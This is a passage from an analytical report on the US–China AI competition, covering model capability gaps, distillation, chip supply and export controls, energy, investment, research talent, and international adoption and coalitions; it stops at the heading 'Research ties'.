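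Chinese models' strengths were already uneven before V4 Pro. In late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against GPT-5's 92%, but solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, against GPT-5's 74%. Chinese models have come closest to American ones on questions with short answers, and have been weaker when working as agents, which requires taking many steps and recovering from their own mistakes.

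### Kimi K3 and the models nobody can buy

CAISI has not published a score for Kimi K3's overall ability. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested only its hacking skills, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one exercise, the models attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American systems did so in six or seven.

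In the other exercise, the models tried to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this for 20 flaws on average, and K3 for none. UK AISI and CAISI based K3's overall hacking score on this benchmark alone, so the score has a wide margin of error, but the gap on the benchmark itself is large enough to be clear without precise statistics.

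Public comparisons also leave out models that American companies don't sell, though CAISI's tables for GLM-5.2 include one, Anthropic's restricted-access Mythos Preview. On the Chrome benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 57 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. The best generally available model in the table, GPT-5.5, scored 41, so counting only public models would have missed almost half of the American lead. On PortBench, however, Mythos Preview scored 80 and GPT-5.5 scored 78, so leaving out Mythos Preview would have made little difference.

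Epoch acknowledges that unreleased models and weaker results on private tests may both lead it to understate how far open models lag. Chinese developers may also hold models back, and nobody outside the companies can compare the best unreleased models from each country. These models matter for national power because a government or a developer can use a system long before the public can.

### Can a follower overtake by copying?

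Some of China's progress comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many requests, records its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the stronger model's parameters, but it gets worked examples of good reasoning or code that would be expensive to produce from scratch.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Several people who examined Kimi K3 think this explains only part of it. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who found the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credited a small, talented team with making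 up for much of its shortage of computing power. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought distillation from Anthropic's models was clearly involved but was far from a full explanation. K3 was also the largest open model so far, and its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, accounts for many of its gains.

K3 may have done poorly at hacking because it was distilled from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying can pass on the skills that benchmarks reward, but not the hacking skills that American companies block their models from demonstrating. The evidence is mixed. GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of American models from February 2026, but its overall ability matched that of models from December 2025, so it was closer to the frontier in the area that the safeguards should protect. V4 Pro also did badly at translating software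 and solving abstract puzzles, which American models do for anyone who asks.

Distillation alone is a poor way to overtake the leader. A developer can't copy a stronger model until it is available, and then needs time to collect its answers, train a new model and release it. If that takes five months, a developer that relied only on distillation would stay at least five months behind, however well it copied. If the leader first keeps its best model private for three months, the lag becomes at least eight months. Imitation also passes on the original's habits more easily than the ability to surpass it.

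A follower that copies can still do its own research, and copying frees money and compute for it. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming, a model can keep improving by trial and error after it has learned all it can from the model it copies. Distillation could therefore bring a Chinese developer near the frontier cheaply, and original research could take it past. Forethought's worry that a leader can't keep its discoveries to itself explains why the American lead is hard to lengthen, but a short lag alone is weak evidence of whether the follower could lead. The best evidence would be a Chinese model that did well on private tests that no American model had yet passed.

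### Shrinking, steady or growing?

The lag has been roughly steady since early 2025, with large swings around an average of about six months. That is much shorter than the 14 months of May 2024. But DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was only five weeks behind on Epoch's revised scores, and no Chinese model in the table has come as close since. Whether China appears to be catching up or falling back therefore depends on whether the comparison starts in 2024 or with R1.

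Estimates disagree on whether the gap has narrowed recently. UK AISI, as NDTV reported, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch put the gap at four months in early 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. K3's gap of 4.4 months in July was a real improvement on the spring, but it depended partly on the top score not rising. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, still had the highest score on the index at the start of September.

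By the autumn the gap had widened again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports Epoch's estimate that GLM 5.3 lags by six to seven months, along with benchmark scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ahmed expects that the lag could reach nine months as export controls tighten and American companies defend themselves against distillation. Bloomberg Intelligence had reported the record low of 3% in October. *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*, in The Straits Times, reports that it now also expects the gap to widen in 2027, mainly because of the chip restrictions Washington added in November. A single release can quickly prove such forecasts wrong. A week before Kimi K3 appeared, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were too short of compute to reach the frontier.

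The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Before reasoning models, the top score Epoch recorded rose by about six points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. Since then it has risen by 14 points a year, so the same lag means a gap of about eight points, which is also the average gap Epoch measured between open and closed models in early 2026.

Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have kept showing China months behind, while commentators have kept describing it as catching up. Chinese models keep reaching levels they could not reach half a year earlier, but so do American models. The first of the Easternisation thesis's four claims is that China is gaining on the United States in AI. The record of the most advanced models since early 2025 supports the weaker claim that China is keeping pace from about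 half a year behind.

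## Which country has more chips, electricity, money and researchers for AI?

The United States has several times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracts far more private investment. China is adding power stations about ten times as fast, publishes more AI papers, and educates more of the leading AI researchers, although many of them work in America. These resources affect who can build and run the next models, while the six-month lag applies to current ones.

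Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, by this measure, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because so little information about it is public. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which a count by location misses.

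New computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute is about two years behind. Chinese models are only about six months behind, so Chinese developers must be making up for much of the shortage, whether by copying, writing more efficient software or using less of their compute to serve customers.

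### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million). The US has other suppliers too. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

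Memory is Huawei's most immediate problem. An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the die to supply it with data. The logic die sits idle when data arrives too slowly. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had only just begun to produce HBM at the start of 2026.

About 750,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use memory that is cheaper and slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls on it took effect, or smuggled in during 2025. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but expects the stockpile to run out this year.

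Epoch AI modelled what Huawei could keep producing with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In that scenario, Nvidia's lead in total compute is roughly its lead in usable memory multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte of memory.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

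CXMT's expansion explains the first row. The company made HBM from about 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, and analysts expect it to use 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. But Nvidia's new chips will do much more arithmetic with each gigabyte, which will offset most of that gain. By 2028, the slower speed of Huawei's chips will limit the company nearly as much as its shortage of memory.

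The slower speed comes largely from manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while Taiwan's TSMC fits 224 million for Nvidia. Export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more.

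Making the die larger is a poor substitute, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. If 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. Huawei's 2025 chip used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its 2026 chip uses two of about 400. On these assumptions, the smaller dies would raise the share that work from 18% to 35%.

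Huawei's long-term answer is to stack logic dies, but it doesn't plan to do this in an AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do so. Epoch AI calculates that, even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Huawei does better on some other measures. Its chips may match Nvidia's in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for some of the work in running a model. It also plans to ship systems that link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But Huawei hasn't published figures showing how well so many chips work together. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, add to the national total, though they draw on the same scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will still get 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, so the other designers could add perhaps half as much as Huawei does.

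The gap is also visible in individual data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a larger site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000, or about a tenth of Colossus 2. That site could reach 388,000 in late 2027.

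### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, but broad controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes those first rules, which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, tightened them a year later. Nvidia responded by selling China weaker chips that stayed within the limits, most recently the H20. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools.

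Policy then became erratic. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule. It required licences for the H20 chip in April 2025 but relented in July. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip by restricting imports.

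In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, outside laboratories had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff. Quaggin (2026) quotes a US official in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* who told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing let in the first deliveries in August, but James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

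Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Reuters reported that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price.

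Smuggling has probably brought more compute into China than these licensed H200 sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total. The estimate draws on two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents documented in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000.

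That agreement adds only limited confidence, because both calculations include some of the same cases and nobody knows what share of smuggling escapes detection. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records provide separate evidence, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips legally by renting them abroad. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American officials suspect of diverting chips, supplies them with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). A rule issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies based in China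 access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's effect on Chinese developers should become clear in 2027.

The policy may change again. During his November visit to China, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips there in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule. China can also restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

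### Do the controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls cite estimates of how much computing power China would gain from chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch's estimates support this, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and Huawei's total output this year is below a million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress also points out that making chips for China may use factory capacity that would otherwise serve customers in the United States.

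Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known critic of the controls. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. This could happen through software. Developers need software tools to make full use of AI chips, and Huawei's tools are years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete the training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If controls push more Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, their complaints and fixes will improve Huawei's tools, which will attract more developers.

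Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to be used for training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* tries to check that claim against engineering estimates.

However, China wanted its own chips before the controls existed. The government's 2017 AI plan already named hardware as a weakness, and the state has since invested heavily in semiconductors (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Beijing later restricted Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips when Washington was willing to allow their sale. Ending the controls on finished chips would therefore probably not make China dependent on Nvidia again.

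The two sides are often talking about different controls. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, so Huang's argument has some force. Controls on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them and how fast those chips are. These controls also encourage Chinese firms to develop replacements, but Epoch AI expects no Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030. For this decade, the evidence suggests that controls on equipment and memory slow China down. The effect of the chip ban is harder to judge, because smuggling and rental have weakened it.

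### Electricity

China has a clear advantage in electricity. It added roughly 540 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. The United States added about 53 GW, according to its Energy Information Administration. Most of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which run only part of the time, so the tenfold ratio overstates the difference in usable power. But the lead is long-standing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reported in 2025 that China had added the equivalent of the entire American grid since 2011.

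Cheap, plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips more tolerable. Huawei's 384-chip system outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack but uses about four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The same article reports that average Chinese electricity prices fell from about $91 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to $56 in some regions in 2025. The Chinese government also steers data centres toward the less populated west. Companies have built dozens in Guizhou Province alone, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

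By a rough calculation, China's AI chips can use very little of this power. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, or 2.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of the capacity China added in 2025.

AI puts more strain on the electricity supply in America, where most AI compute ends up. Nvidia's newest chips draw over a kilowatt each, so its 2026 output needs more than 6 GW before cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls power a key constraint and notes that a single 1 GW site draws as much as a million American homes. The strain is already raising grid operators' costs. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, holds auctions to secure generating capacity in advance, and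 the price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28. Power shortages have raised costs and caused delays, but American companies have still built the world's largest AI data centres, and the country has so far kept its lead.

### Money

Stanford's AI Index 2026 puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. The figures cover money that investors put into companies. They exclude most of China's state funding and what large companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue.

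China's national and local governments invest through "guidance funds", which work like venture capital firms but pursue official goals. Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) that these funds had put about $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Even if all of it had arrived in the last ten of those years, that would be about $18 billion a year. Adding that to China's private total for 2025 would still bring it to only about a ninth of the American figure. China also pays for the industry less directly, for example through a national chip fund that raised about $47 billion in 2024.

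Estimates that include companies' own spending show a smaller gap. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* put American companies' investment at four to five times Chinese companies', but didn't give enough detail to check the figure. American companies also have more revenue. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Salaries and construction cost less in China, so a dollar buys more there, except when it is spent on smuggled Nvidia chips.

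### Researchers

China publishes more AI research than any other country. According to the 2025 edition of the AI Index, it accounted for 23.2% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and 22.6% of citations. These shares depend on the counting method. If three authors at Chinese universities write a paper with one at an American university, "whole counting" credits each country with one paper, while "fractional counting" credits China with three quarters of a paper and the United States with one quarter. Both methods go by the author's employer, so the work of a Chinese scientist at Stanford counts as American. Publication totals also count a minor paper the same as a breakthrough. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023, the United States had 50 and China had 34.

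The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. In 2022, 47% of them had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019. Among the top 2% of the field, 57% still worked in the United States and 12% in China. These figures are now four years old, and they probably understate the talent in American companies because they leave out researchers whose employers keep their best work secret.

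America's position depends on Chinese researchers continuing to come and stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still did. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to the AI Index 2026. China can also train strong teams entirely at home. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked abroad.

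### The tightest limit

Electricity and the supply of researchers support the Easternisation thesis, while chips and money count against it. But an abundance of one input only partly makes up for a shortage of another. China can use its spare electricity to run inefficient chips, but only as many as it can make or obtain. Money can build memory factories, though they take years to reach full output. Skilled researchers are probably the best substitute, since they can design models that need less compute.

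China's tightest limit in late 2026 is its supply of advanced chips, above all the memory inside them. The United States is short of chips too, though its supply is much larger than China's. CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on how quickly anyone can add AI compute, and most of the best American-designed chips are made in Taiwan.

The commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters advanced lithography while American companies run short of power. Both conditions matter because China can't turn its surplus electricity into much more compute without better chips, and American companies can keep expanding too unless they face a serious power shortage.

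## Which country puts AI to wider use, at home and abroad?

China installs far more factory robots than the United States and has set ambitious targets for AI use, but a larger share of Americans probably use AI. Abroad, developers download Chinese models more often than American ones, but American companies earn most of the money. If Jeffrey Ding is right that power goes to the country that spreads a technology most widely, these differences matter more than the six-month gap between the two countries' best models.

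### China's AI Plus policy

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its "AI Plus" policy on 26 August 2025, according to *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the policy, ministries and local governments are to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and international cooperation. The policy's targets are a "penetration rate" for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

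The passage that sets these targets doesn't define the penetration rate. Officials count AI smartphones and AI personal computers as smart devices, and Global Times' *More than 30% of China's large industrial enterprises have adopted AI* reports that annual shipments passed 100 million in 2025. Shipments passed 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. China could therefore get close to the target as people replace their old phones, even if few of them change how they work.

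A separate plan for factories has more concrete goals. By 2027 the government wants three to five large AI models for industry, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 100 specialised datasets, according to Qazinform's *China sets sights on global leadership in industrial AI by 2027*. It will also select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", the term used in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. China has several hundred thousand larger industrial firms, so the 1,000 look like examples for the rest to copy.

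### Firms, people and robots

In late 2026 an official of China's industry ministry said AI adoption among larger manufacturers was over 30%, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan*. The ministry had already given "over 30%" for large industrial firms in July, so the two statements don't show how fast use is growing. Neither report explains what counts as adoption, so a factory with one camera that spots defects might count the same as one that has reorganised all its production around AI.

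The closest American figure comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys firms of all sizes, while the Chinese figure of 30% leaves out manufacturers with annual revenue below 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and accounting, the share rose to about 17%. If a change of wording can add that much, the gap between 17% and 30% can't be used to rank the two countries.

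Estimates of personal use vary just as much, but they agree that a larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China. Microsoft estimated, mainly from activity on its own products, that 28% of working-age Americans and 16% of working-age Chinese used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Surveys give higher figures for both countries. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2025 that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, while China's official internet registry counted 515 million users, or 36.5% of the population. China still has more users in total because its population is larger.

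Some Chinese use of AI depends on subsidies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and other companies have spent tens of billions of yuan on cheap drinks, travel discounts and other offers for people who order through AI, according to People's Daily's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy*. A customer who orders one cup of tea through AI may count as a user, but the order does little for productivity.

China installs far more industrial robots than the United States, but about as many per manufacturing worker. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 installed in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. China has roughly 100 million manufacturing workers and the United States about 13 million, so each country added about three robots per thousand workers. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI. Humanoid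 robots depend on it more, and Chinese officials expected factories to build 100,000 of them in 2026. Production figures don't show how many of these robots do useful work. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told Congress that Chinese carmakers were still experimenting with humanoids on their assembly lines.

### Does China need the best models?

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks that cheap AI for particular jobs will matter more than the best general model. In *China's AI Strategy* he compares American developers to Daoists in search of immortality, and Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who keeps improving. He argues that small gains in mines, ports, hospitals and workshops add up, and that American hopes of superintelligence feed an investment bubble. His main example is a visit to one automation company, which proves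 little about the wider economy.

Chan makes the argument more carefully. He grants that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and a race to artificial general intelligence were all that mattered. But he thinks Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption, and the use of AI in physical products such as cars, drones and robots.

The quality of the model matters more when a job has many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and a cheaper one 98%, many firms would choose the cheaper model for a single step, such as checking a photograph of a weld. But if a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the better model succeeds 61% of the time and the cheaper one 36%. Chinese models have been weakest at long tasks, so Di's argument is more convincing for inspection and machine control than for software development or scientific research.

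Cheap models also don't favour China by themselves, because American firms can use them too. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, according to Chan. China's advantage has to come from things that can't be downloaded, such as its factories, its battery and sensor suppliers, and engineers who can fit AI to a production line. Chan thinks American companies have the best AI models for robots but may struggle to manufacture robots on China's scale.

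In a 2023 article, Ding argued that China had a "diffusion deficit", ranking much higher on international measures of innovation than on measures of how well new technology spreads through an economy. He warned that the success of consumer services such as mobile payments had given outsiders too favourable an impression of the rest of the economy. His finding may be out of date, because it predates AI Plus, which targets this weakness. However, the adoption figures published since are too vague to show that China has overcome the problem, and Global Times still lists high deployment costs among the obstacles to wider use.

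### Who uses Chinese models abroad?

Most of the evidence about open-weight models comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found in 2025 that Chinese developers had accounted for about 17% of downloads over the previous year, and American developers for about 16%. According to Chan, by April 2026 Chinese models had also passed American ones in total downloads and in how often other developers built models from them. Hugging Face reported that by October 2025 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen alone.

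Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same file many times, and a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. Download counts also leave out copies from other websites and closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can't be downloaded.

Data on paid use show that American companies have a clear lead, and their lead in revenue is even larger. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers pay for many competing models through one account, studied its own traffic in 2025. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of the text on average over a year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. These figures probably overstate China's share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

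Chinese AI seems to do relatively well in developing countries. Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which matters most where few people can afford a subscription. But a smaller share of people in Africa use AI at all, so DeepSeek could still have only a modest number of users there. Chan adds that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services in emerging markets.

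### How use could become influence

Di wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. Influence might follow in several steps:

1. A health ministry in a developing country builds a service on a Chinese open-weight model because the model is free and works well. Its programmers learn to use the tools that come with it.
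2. The ministry needs computers to run the service. A Chinese cloud company may offer the best price, partly because Chinese developers adapt their models to Chinese chips. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips from the day of its release.
3. The ministry's records accumulate in the cloud company's data centre, and moving them becomes expensive. The ministry also comes to rely on the developer for new versions and security fixes.
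4. The government writes its technical rules around the system it already has. Other Chinese products then meet the rules easily, while American companies have to adapt theirs.
5. Beijing, or a company under pressure from it, can threaten to raise prices, delay updates or end the service.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) worry about the fourth step in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They argue that setting standards can strengthen a country's technological lead and give its companies an edge abroad, and that the spread of cheap Chinese models could entrench Chinese standards.

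But the process can easily stop after the first step. The ministry can run a downloaded model on its own computers or on computers rented from an American company. The developer can't switch that copy off and doesn't receive the ministry's data, which matters if, as Di thinks, supremacy in AI will depend partly on capturing the data of billions of people. Switching to another model may be easy too. Meta's Llama was the standard open-weight model until Qwen overtook it, and developers who moved from Llama to Qwen can switch again.

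Gideon Rachman described China gaining influence by turning investment on and off. Beijing could do the same with a cloud contract, but not with a model that people have already downloaded. Cloud contracts and use of DeepSeek's own chatbot are therefore better evidence of Chinese leverage than downloads are.

The freedom to run a model independently is also less useful to a poor country than to a rich one. Even at half a byte per parameter, just loading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A government without such hardware has to rent it or choose a smaller model.

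### WAICO and Pax Silica

China has also sought influence through diplomacy. It proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, an AI "capacity-building" plan for developing countries in 2024 and a governance action plan in 2025. In May 2026, its vice minister of science and technology promoted China's role in shaping UN rules on AI. The United States has been wary of such forums. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's efforts may be more show than substance, but they think the efforts earn China goodwill.

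On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the needs of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is independent of the United Nations (Caixin Global, 2026), though the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Its founders are drawn partly from Africa (ten countries) and Asia (twelve), including South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia, and also include Brazil and Russia. By November WAICO had 38 signatories, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

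The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among WAICO's founders. China has invited both the EU and the United States to join. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

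China's most specific promise so far is small. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If the places went only to WAICO's other 37 signatories, each would get about 27 a year. Cheap computing power would probably do more than training to tie these countries to China, but China is short of chips itself.

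Pax Silica, the American-led coalition, deals mainly with supply chains for chips, minerals and energy. It started in December 2025 with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, while The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) counted 24 in October, plus Taiwan, which takes part without signing. The European Commission signed for the EU in June.

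Jacob Helberg, the American official who created Pax Silica, said its goal was to "make America the arsenal of AI in this century". But the founding declaration is non-binding, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026), and the State Department's fund for the project is $250 million. Four American technology companies planned to spend 2,600 times as much in 2026, mostly on data centres.

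In November the United States and nine partners went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mainly sets out shared principles and a plan for working groups, so its effect will depend on what those groups do.

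Pax Silica is stronger in hardware because its participants make most of the world's advanced chips, the memory for them and the machines that produce both. WAICO consists mostly of countries that buy AI technology, so it offers China customers and diplomatic support. But Pax Silica depends on China, which does about 80% of the world's rare-earth refining. Pax Silica's members are the nearest thing to the bloc that Forethought imagined outgrowing the rest of the world, but their declaration is non-binding and doesn't stop them from trading with China. Countries can also join both groups. Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and appears in the list of Pax Silica members in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

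### Research ties

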